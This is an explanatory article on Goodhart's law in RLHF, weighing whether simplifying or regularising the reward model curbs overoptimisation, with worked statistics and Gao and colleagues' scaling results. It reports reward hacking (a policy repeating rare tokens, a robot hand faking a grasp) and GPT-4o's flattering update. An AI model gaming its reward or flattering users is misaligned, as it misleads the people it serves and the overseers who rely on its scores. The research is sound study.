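# Regularisation as a remedy for Goodharting: when simplifying a proxy objective helps and when it fails

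## What are Goodharting, overfitting and regularisation?

Goodharting means losing a goal by optimising a measure that stands in for it. Suppose a school system wants educated children but cannot observe education directly, so it rewards test scores. At first, scores and learning rise together. Then teachers begin to drill for the test, and scores keep rising while learning stalls or falls. Education is the true objective, which is what the designer wants but usually cannot measure in full. The test score is the proxy, the measurable objective that people or machines optimise instead.

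Goodharting is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart as saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording. Researchers who work on language models usually call Goodharting overoptimisation.

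Overfitting in machine learning looks much like Goodharting, and regularisation is a standard cure for it. If overfitting is a case of Goodharting, regularisation might also help with other cases, and designers ought to make their proxies simpler than the version that best fits the data.

### Overfitting in four data points

Suppose that a quantity $y$ is in truth equal to $x$, and that someone measures it at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ with a poor instrument, which reads 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3. A cubic polynomial has four adjustable coefficients, enough to pass exactly through all four readings:

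$$y = 0.5x^3 - 2.25x^2 + 3.25x$$

Its error on the readings is zero. It is somewhat wrong between them, giving 1.875 at $x = 2.5$, and far more wrong beyond them, giving 9 at $x = 4$ and 22.5 at $x = 5$. The best straight line, $y = 0.15 + 0.9x$, misses every reading, with squared errors that add up to 0.45. But it is close to the truth at all three of these points, giving 2.4 at $x = 2.5$, 3.75 at $x = 4$ and 4.65 at $x = 5$.

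The cubic has overfitted, meaning that it follows chance features of the sample so closely that it performs worse on new data. The drop in performance is mild on points like those in the sample (in-distribution) and severe on points unlike them (out-of-distribution).

Regularisation is any penalty, constraint or procedure that gives up some fit in return for a simpler or less extreme solution. In this example one could choose the curve $f(x) = a_0 + a_1x + bx^2 + cx^3$ that minimises

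$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,(b^2 + c^2)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the fitted curve is the cubic, and as $\lambda$ grows it flattens towards the straight line. Blunter ways to get a simpler curve are forbidding the $x^2$ and $x^3$ terms and early stopping, which halts a step-by-step fitting procedure before it has minimised the error. The penalty helps because the true relationship in this example happens to be simple, even though it adds no new measurements of $y$.

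In terms of Goodhart's law, the error on the four readings is the proxy, and the error on all the unmeasured points is the true objective. The straight line has a larger error on the four readings but a smaller error on the unmeasured points.

### How a language model gets its proxy

Much of the evidence on Goodharting comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chatbots. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared. Developers take a model that predicts text and tune it on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. The usual loss for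 one comparison is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. Finally, the developers optimise the policy, the language model's probability distribution over responses, against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. In both cases, the reward model is the proxy, and the true objective is what people would really want from the chatbot.

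Researchers track how far this optimisation has gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy from which training started:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is than under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and training shifts them to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51 nats. This asymmetry is one reason why, as Lambert notes, KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners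 often call it "KL distance". For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses moves the policy by about 5.9 nats.

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which leaves it less free to change in ways that raise the reward.

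### The proposal and the first reply to it

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how optimising against a reward model affects the true objective. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the training labels. The paper's survey of related work notes in passing that overfitting can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law, where the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the actual objective includes performance on data outside that sample.

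leogao, in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, and one reader picked out that remark. Training on one dataset and deploying on other data, the reader observed, involves a single level of proxy. RLHF has a second. Developers fit a proxy utility function (the reward model) to one dataset, use it to train a policy on another, and deploy the policy on a third. The reader went on to ask whether the analogy makes regularisation "the general solution to Goodharting". There would be a trade-off, but a simpler proxy should overfit less and be more robust, so perhaps designers should simplify it beyond the point that maximises its fit to the training data.

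On a mild reading, that suggestion is ordinary good practice, which means accepting a worse fit to the training comparisons and choosing the penalty at which the reward model best predicts held-out comparisons. A bolder reading calls for an even simpler reward model that predicts the held-out comparisons slightly worse. Only the bolder reading goes beyond standard textbook advice. The second level of proxy gives a reason for it, because held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training ones, whereas an optimised policy produces responses unlike either.

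A commenter in the same thread agreed with this description but identified three gaps in RLHF. The first is between training and deployment, because reward models and policies become less valid out of distribution. The second is between the data and the reward model, which captures the comparisons imperfectly. The third is between intent and data, because the comparisons record what looked good to the judges, which may not be what they wanted.

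Regularisation is meant to narrow the gap between training and deployment. It deliberately widens the gap between the training comparisons and the reward model, since a simplified model fits the comparisons less closely. It leaves the gap between intent and data roughly unchanged. Error of this last kind is called misspecification, and more data of the same kind would not remove it from the proxy. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training had included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Offline benchmarks looked good, and people in comparison tests preferred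 the new version. The votes themselves favoured flattery, so a smoother model of the votes would probably have favoured it too.

The reply's author thought regularisation would probably help a lot but doubted it would be enough, mainly because the simplest pattern that fits the data may itself be a bad one. The paper's experiments can't test the gap between intent and data, because its gold reward model produces the labels, and leogao wrote that this gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective.

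### The strong version of Goodhart's law

*Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2022), an essay by a machine-learning researcher, is the most developed statement of the analogy between Goodharting and overfitting. On the usual reading of Goodhart's law, he writes, the goal eventually stops improving as people optimise the proxy. In his "strong version", when people optimise a proxy effectively enough, the thing it measures gets worse, often much worse than if they had done nothing. He regards this as near-universal in machine learning and also expects it in schools, markets and elections. Since machine learning has known remedies for overfitting, he asks how each might transfer to these other settings.

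| Remedy | In machine learning | Examples from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Align the proxy better | Collect training data that resemble conditions of use | Change laws and incentives so that they encourage the wanted behaviour directly |
| Add a penalty | Charge for the squared size of the parameters | A small fee for every email; court fees that grow with the square of the number of lawsuits |
| Inject noise | Jitter the inputs or parameters at random | Quizzes at random times, so that students cram less |
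| Stop early | Halt when error on validation data starts to rise | Suspend trading when volatility passes a threshold |
| Restrict capacity | Use a model too small to overfit | Limits on campaign finance |
| Increase capacity | Use a model far larger than the data require | Basic research in clean energy |

The last two rows describe opposite approaches, and a small experiment in the essay shows why both can work. Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters could not hit the points but passed smoothly near them. The model with 10 parameters hit them all, but only by taking extreme values everywhere else. The model with 10,000 parameters also hit them all and ran smoothly in between. In this example, overfitting is worst when capacity roughly matches the size of the task, so a regularised model need not be small, and adding capacity to a proxy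 can make it better behaved.

The essay is weak evidence about institutions. Sohl-Dickstein tests none of the social remedies and says he does not vouch for all of them. He also calls it a terrible idea to apply the "increase capacity" remedy to institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing misaligned goals.

### Where the analogy strains

Strictly, overfitting is a widening gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. A classifier whose accuracy rises from 80 to 99 per cent on its training data and from 78 to 80 per cent on new data is overfitting in this sense, even though it is still getting better on new data. Goodharting, in the sense that worries people, is an absolute decline in the true objective. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges this difference in a note and gives it as his reason for wanting a separate name.

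In his lecture slides, Lambert instead distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting by calling it a problem of measurement, not generalisation. A policy that overoptimises does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right metric. In overfitting, by contrast, accuracy on the training data and on held-out data both measure the same task.

I̶t is a useful distinction, but it is too clean.

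One of Lambert's examples of overoptimisation is a policy that repeats rare tokens because an artefact of the reward model's training gives them high scores. This is reward hacking, because the policy scores highly on the proxy without serving the true objective. The reward model has also failed to generalise to text unlike its training comparisons, much as the cubic fails at $x = 5$, and Lambert lists overfitting of the reward model as a possible cause of overoptimisation. GPT-4o's flattery fits his description far better, since in that case the measurements themselves were misleading.

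Another forum post, *x is not about y is not about psychology*, also described overfitting as machine learning's version of Goodhart's law, and regularisation as a "drag" on the optimisation. A commenter raised a further objection, arguing that regularisation works because the most prominent patterns in data are the ones most likely to hold elsewhere, whereas Goodhart's law involves agents whose goals differ from the designer's, and a simple rule may be easier for them to exploit. The reply in the thread was that a proxy also gets less reliable whenever one searches a larger pool of options, even without an adversary, and that regularisation addresses this part of the problem. For example, a job advertised more widely draws more applicants who merely look good on paper. The reply acknowledged that other things matter as well, such as whether applicants know the hiring criteria.

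### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Part of this disagreement comes from using one name for several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, expanding on Garrabrant's post of 30 December 2017, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. They write $G(s)$ for the value of the goal in state $s of a system and $M(s)$ for the value of the proxy. A decision-maker keeps only the states in which $M(s)$ reaches some threshold. Readers of Garrabrant's post suggested the running example of height as a proxy for basketball skill.

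Regressional Goodhart arises because the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Whoever selects for a high proxy value selects partly for lucky noise. Very tall people are better than average at basketball, but the best player in the world is not the tallest. When goal and noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected value of the goal, given a proxy value $m$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

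With equal variances, an option that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. Gao and colleagues, who derive a more general form of this result, point out that the goal still rises on average whenever the proxy does, so regressional Goodhart of this kind cannot by itself make things worse. For the pure case, Garrabrant therefore advises taking the option with the highest proxy value and expecting some disappointment, since a lower-scoring option would be worth less on average. The result depends on well-behaved noise and does not cover heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially.

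In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. In Garrabrant's abstract example, proxy and goal are positively correlated across a cloud of points, but only points inside a large circle are possible. The point with the highest proxy value in a small sample tends to have a good goal value, but in an enormous sample it lies at the far edge of the circle, where the goal is near zero. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the decline in their experiments. Garrabrant recommends regularisation against extremal Goodhart, along with quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the high-scoring options instead of taking the top one.

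Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. For example, a coach who notices that tall teams win might give players high-heeled shoes, which would make them taller without helping them win, and would cause more injuries. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

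Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, who knows or guesses the measure and works to satisfy it. For example, college players exaggerate their height to impress scouts. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this kind in their experiments because their models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies. They warned that their results might no longer hold once models became capable enough.

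Garrabrant supports using regularisation, which favours simpler models, against extremal Goodhart. This seems to conflict with Manheim and Garrabrant's joint paper, which lists "overly parsimonious models" among the causes of extremal Goodhart. For example, a designer might fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range, then optimise into a region where those terms dominate.

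### Regularising the proxy and regularising the optimiser

The two texts are about different objects. RLHF solves two optimisation problems in a row, and each has room for a penalty:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big[\text{loss}(r;\ \text{comparisons}) + \lambda\,\Omega(r)\big]$$

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Here $\Omega(r)$ is some measure of the reward model's complexity. Raising $\lambda$ regularises the proxy, which changes which responses score highly. Raising $\beta$ regularises the optimiser, which leaves the scores unchanged but limits how far the policy goes to increase them. Choosing a smaller $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling, or ending reinforcement learning early, also restrains the optimiser. Garrabrant's advice on extremal Goodhart is to pick an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that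 it leads far from the conditions in which the proxy was learned. This advice concerns $\beta$, while the warning against parsimonious models concerns $\lambda$.

Overfitting and Goodharting are easy to confuse in RLHF because the reward model is involved in both. It is the thing being chosen in the first problem and the proxy being optimised in the second. In curve fitting, only the curve is chosen, so the penalty applies to the curve. In RLHF, regularisation can mean using a simpler reward model, a more conservative policy, or both, and a result about one is not automatically evidence about the other. A conservative policy can stay where a crude reward model is still accurate, while a simpler reward model may just have its errors in different places, which a policy optimised without constraint can still exploit.

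Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty on the policy, but that most reward models have no regularisation beyond their standard loss. The LessWrong proposal is about $\lambda$, which developers mostly leave at zero.

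## Why might a simpler proxy be safer to optimise?

The case for a simpler proxy rests on an old finding in statistics that adding a little bias to an unbiased estimate can bring it closer to the truth.

In the four-point example, suppose someone repeats the four readings many times, with independent instrument errors of variance $v$, and refits both curves each time. At $x = 4$ the cubic predicts $-y_0 + 4y_1 - 6y_2 + 4y_3$, where $y_0$ to $y_3$ are the readings, so it magnifies the error in $y_2$ sixfold. The variance of its prediction is $(1 + 16 + 36 + 16)v = 69v$, compared with only $1.5v$ for the straight line at the same point.

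Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)$$

The first part is the squared bias, where bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. The second is the variance, the scatter of the predictions from one sample to the next. Making a model simpler usually lowers the variance and raises the bias, which is called the bias–variance trade-off.

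When the truth is $y = x$, neither curve is biased, and the line has a much lower expected squared error. If the truth is instead $y = x^2$, the line predicts 11 on average at $x = 4$, where the correct value is 16, so its expected squared error is $25 + 1.5v$. The cubic can represent the truth exactly, so its error is still $69v$. The line still has the lower error whenever $v$ exceeds about 0.37, so a model known to have the wrong shape can predict better than one with the right shape if the data are noisy enough.

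Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that for ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the coefficients, some positive penalty always gives a lower mean squared error than no penalty. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) restates this existence theorem. But the theorem doesn't show how to choose the penalty, and the best one depends on the true coefficients, which nobody knows.

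### The optimiser's curse

Optimisation adds a problem beyond those of prediction. An optimiser selects the options with the highest predicted values, and these are disproportionately the ones that the proxy overestimates.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the problem for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three investments are all truly worth zero, and an investor estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An investor who picks the highest should therefore expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

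Differences between the options' true values weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler reported before their 2007 correction of a simulation error. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

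Overfitting works the same way, since fitting a curve means choosing the coefficients that score best out of many possible settings. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) draws this connection for data-driven decisions, where the decision with the best average result on past data tends to do worse on new data.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is mainly an error in forecasting rather than in choosing. Someone who always takes the better-looking of two options may be deciding as well as anyone could, but will still overestimate what those decisions are worth.

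When noise is normal, the regressional formula from the taxonomy of Goodhart effects corrects a score by multiplying it by its reliability, the share of the score's variance that comes from real differences. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses this formula to calculate how far the true value of the highest-scoring of $N$ options falls below its score. The shortfall is $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})(1 - \text{reliability})}$ times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is about 2.5 for 100 options. If true values and noise both have variance 1, the highest-scoring of 100 options scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. Arbuzov notes that the same rule covers the regressional part of overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling.

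Multiplying every score by the reliability, here one half, removes the disappointment. It also leaves the scores in the same order, so the same option wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, separates the aim of estimating the winner's value from the aim of minimising regret, and finds that the best correction depends on the aim. A proxy that was merely more cautious about everything would give better forecasts and the same choices. (Training with a KL penalty is an exception of a sort. Halving every reward there has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so it restrains the optimiser.)

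### When the errors are unequal

Shrinkage can change which option is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. For example, two groups of 100 options might both have true values with variance 1, but noise with variance 0.25 in the reliable group and 4 in the noisy group.

The best score averages 2.8 in the reliable group and 5.6 in the noisy group, so the top raw score almost always comes from the noisy group. But reliability is 0.8 in the reliable group and only 0.2 in the noisy group, so the reliable group's best scorer is worth about 2.2 on average and the noisy group's about 1.1. Someone who multiplies each score by its group's reliability before choosing will usually take the reliable group's best scorer.

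The noisy options' true values are as good as the others'. The mistake is to treat a 5.6 from a poor instrument as better news than a 2.8 from a good one. Applying a fixed bar to scores of uneven reliability repeats this mistake. With a bar at 2, about 19 per cent of the noisy group would pass, but only 4 per cent of the reliable group. Arbuzov lists this over-admission among the known effects of unequal noise, along with the tendency of small units, such as small schools, to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking.

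The loss is larger when the noisy options are also bad. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth \$10 each, estimated with a standard deviation of \$2, and five worth −\$20 each, estimated with a standard deviation of \$100. One of the bad five has the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

Unequal noise can even make the true objective fall as the proxy rises. If the two groups of 100 are pooled without labels, an option that scores 2.2 is worth 0.86 on average, because it may well come from the reliable group. An option that scores 3.5 is worth only 0.80, because it almost certainly comes from the noisy group. At still higher scores, the average slowly rises again. *A normative theory of luck* describes a related but stronger effect from management research, a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success is a bad sign because it tends to occur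 in settings where early luck compounds and overwhelms merit.

Normally distributed noise at a single level cannot produce a decline like the one Gao and colleagues saw in their experiments with reward models, but unequal noise can. Heavy-tailed error can too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that such error can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

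### A fitted proxy with one rare feature

A reward model learns how much various features of a response matter and scores new responses by those features, so an error about one feature affects every response that has it. The size of these errors varies between features, depending largely on how often each one appears in the data.

Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in clarity and in the number of jokes. The designer has 101 ratings, each with noise of variance 1. One hundred measure the value of one unit of clarity, and one measures the value of one unit of jokes. Without a penalty, the estimated weight on clarity is the average of the 100 clarity ratings, with a standard error of 0.1. The estimated weight on jokes is the single joke rating, with a standard error of 1.

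Ridge regression adds a charge of $k$ times the sum of the squared weights. For a feature with $s$ observations and an unpenalised estimate $\hat w$, it chooses the $w$ that minimises

$$s\,(w - \hat w)^2 + k\,w^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \hat w \cdot \frac{s}{s + k}$$

With $k = 9$, the weight on clarity keeps 92 per cent of its size and the weight on jokes keeps 10 per cent. If the features are correlated, the same rule applies to uncorrelated combinations of them, as *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) explains. *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (2023) describes the shrinkage as strongest in the directions that carry the least information. The penalty also introduces bias, and *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that this bias increases in every component as the penalty grows.

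An optimiser now uses the fitted weights to change the chatbot's answers. It can change the two features in any mixture, provided the squares of the two changes add up to 1. The proxy is highest when the changes are proportional to the fitted weights.

Suppose that the true weights are 1 for clarity and 0.2 for jokes. The one joke in the data happened to be received very well, so the unpenalised estimates are 1 for clarity and 1.2 for jokes. The optimiser then puts more effort into jokes than into clarity. The gain predicted by the proxy is 1.56, but the true gain is 0.79. Working on clarity alone would have produced a true gain of 1.00.

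The table gives the results for several penalties. Its last column belongs to a second case, in which the rare feature is invented quotations.

| Penalty $k$ | Share of the rare weight kept | Forecast gain, jokes | True gain, jokes | True gain, invented quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.56 | 0.79 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Very large | Almost none | Almost 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
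| Best possible | | | 1.02 | 2.24 |

In the jokes example, the penalty works as its advocates hope, and at $k = 9$ the optimiser gets almost all of the available true gain. The forecast is too low, but this does not harm the choice, because multiplying both weights by the same factor would have changed the forecast and left the true gain at 0.79.

The example also gives some support to the bolder reading of the LessWrong proposal, that designers should simplify a proxy beyond the point where it predicts best. If new ratings come in the same proportions, a hundred about clarity for each one about jokes, a penalty of about 2 predicts them best, but a penalty of about 5 leads to the best choice. The mistake about jokes adds only about 0.01 to the mean squared error on new ratings, which is already 1 from noise alone, but the optimiser can still make jokes its main activity.

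### The same penalty when the rare feature matters

In the second case, the true weight on invented quotations is −2. People would mind them a great deal, but the data contain only one, and the person who rated it only partly noticed it. The estimated weights are 1 for clarity and −1 for invented quotations.

Without a penalty, the optimiser puts equal effort into clarifying answers and removing the quotations, for a true gain of 2.12 out of a possible 2.24. A penalty of 9 shrinks the weight on quotations from −1 to −0.1. The optimiser then puts nearly all its effort into clarity, and the gain falls to 1.21. With a very large penalty, it puts almost no effort into removing the quotations. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses the limiting case, where the proxy omits a valued feature altogether and optimisation can drive that feature to its lowest possible level.

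Both cases have the same amount of evidence about the rare feature, and in both the estimate is off by one standard error. The results do not depend on these particular errors. Averaged over many draws of the rare feature's rating, a penalty of 9 raises the true gain from about 0.8 to 1.0 for the jokes and lowers it from about 2.1 to 1.4 for the quotations.

Ridge regression discounts whatever is rare in the data. This is right if the rare signal is mostly noise but wrong if it is a faint trace of something people care about, and there are too few rare examples to tell which. Hoerl and Kennard's theorem holds in both cases, but the penalty that gives the lowest expected squared error for the rare weight is 25 for the jokes and 0.25 for the quotations.

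Generalised ridge regression allows each feature to have its own penalty, so a designer who knew that invented quotations were a serious problem could give that feature a small one. The designer would have to know this from a source other than the ratings.

### A penalty is a prior

Bayesian statistics makes this outside knowledge explicit. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights, called the prior, and updates it on the data to get the posterior. As *Fast Marginal Likelihood Estimation of the Ridge Parameter(s) in Ridge Regression* (2014) explains, ridge regression corresponds to a normal prior for each weight, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one observation.

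The regressional formula then gives the ridge rule directly. The variance of the true weight is $\sigma^2/k$, the variance of the error in its estimate is $\sigma^2/s$, and the reliability works out as

$$\frac{\sigma^2/k}{\sigma^2/k + \sigma^2/s} = \frac{s}{s + k}$$

So ridge regression gives each weight the correction that cures the optimiser's curse, if the prior is right. In the chatbot example, a penalty of 9 is equivalent to assuming that the weights have a standard deviation of one third. A true weight of 0.2 is unremarkable under that assumption, but a weight of −2 is six standard deviations from zero, which makes it almost impossible. With a penalty of 1, the same weight is only two standard deviations from zero.

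Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy in which analysts put a prior on the true values, model the accuracy of each estimate, and rank the options by posterior mean. If the prior and error model are correct, this removes the expected disappointment and picks the best option that the evidence can identify. There would then be no reason to simplify further, since the same posterior mean would be best for both predicting and choosing. The case for simplifying further rests on cruder practice, in which a designer tunes one penalty for all features on data where some of them hardly appear.

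One reader of lukeprog's post objected that the adjusted values are still estimates. The adjustment rests on earlier judgements about the options and the size of the errors, and those judgements can be wrong. Arbital adds that we should expect a wide search to find the places where they are wrong.

Suppose that true values have variance 1 and an analyst believes every score has noise of variance 0.25. The analyst is right about 99 options in every 100, but the remaining one is mislabelled and has noise of variance 4. Because the analyst shrinks all the scores equally, the option with the highest raw score is still chosen. Among 100 options, the mislabelled one is chosen about one time in ten, and the chosen option is worth about 2.1 on average. Among 10,000 options, 100 of them mislabelled, a mislabelled one is chosen more than nine times in ten, and the average value of the choice drops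 to about 1.3, although the best-scoring correctly labelled option is worth about 3.4. The larger search gives a worse result even though the analyst's beliefs are just as accurate.

A version of this occurs in Meta's online experiments, where the same data are used both to choose a product change and to estimate its effect. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior under this kind of selection. They propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

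Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) because it assumes that the prior is objectively correct, or at least that one of the hypotheses in it is true. A designer's hypotheses about what people want are unlikely to include the exact truth. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several problems that can follow when they don't, including miscalibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of an average. Demski also doubts that averaging over many imperfect objectives makes the result safe to optimise hard, since the average is itself an imperfect objective.

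He thinks calibration is a better answer to regressional Goodhart. A calibrated forecaster's estimates have no systematic error that someone could correct from their size, and a long record of disappointments would force such a forecaster to lower the high ones. But this correction requires a record. *AISC team report*, from a group that studied milder forms of optimisation, points out that the best-looking actions usually lie outside the regions where designers have plenty of data, so an optimiser always relies heavily on its prior. At $k = 9$, nine tenths of the chatbot's weight on jokes or invented quotations comes from the prior and one tenth from the single rating.

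## Is a smaller reward model harder to exploit?

The most literal way to simplify a reward model is to give it fewer parameters. The experiments that prompted the LessWrong proposal had already tested this, and larger reward models were harder to exploit.

### The 2022 experiment

Measuring Goodharting takes many true scores, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to score pairs of responses to the same prompt, and always labelled the higher-scoring response as the better one. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reinforcement learning.

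One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses is "A sponge", which scores 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 is a sentence about tornadoes, which scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. But single prompts are noisy, and the gold model also gives some odd scores. The best of 30,000 is a description of a pothole, which scores 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge.

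Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a regular curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is roughly

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and each proxy. The coefficient $\alpha$ represents the steady benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ represents how quickly that benefit wears off. If $\beta$ were zero, the gold score would keep rising in a straight line.

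The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the policy is worse than the initial policy. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve peaks at $d = 2.5$ (a KL divergence of about 6 nats) with a gain of 1.25. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently and peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

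Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the second can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the first using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using the Goodhart taxonomy. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, so the amount by which $\alpha$ falls short of the proxy's slope would be regressional Goodhart. The paper attributes $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not separate the two mechanisms.

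### What size and data changed

The coefficient $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. If smaller proxies were harder to exploit, it would have risen instead. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on size, so the advantage of a larger proxy was almost entirely that it stayed reliable further from the starting point.

More data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had a validation loss of 0.686, close to the $\log 2$ (0.693) expected from random guessing, while those trained on 8,000 reached 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons only reduced the loss to 0.684, so the poor performance came from too little data rather than too few training steps.

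Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They also reported that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. They found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever their size.

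The design may make large proxies look better than they are. All the proxies had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model, and a 3-billion-parameter proxy resembles the 6-billion-parameter gold model more closely than a tiny proxy does. The larger proxy might therefore reproduce the gold model's quirks more easily than it would human judgement. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could prevent their results from applying in real settings.

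### Why parameter count is a poor measure of simplicity

The statistical case for simpler proxies does not depend on the number of parameters, so these results are weaker evidence against it than they appear. In the chatbot example, the penalty changed the sizes of the two weights but left their number the same.

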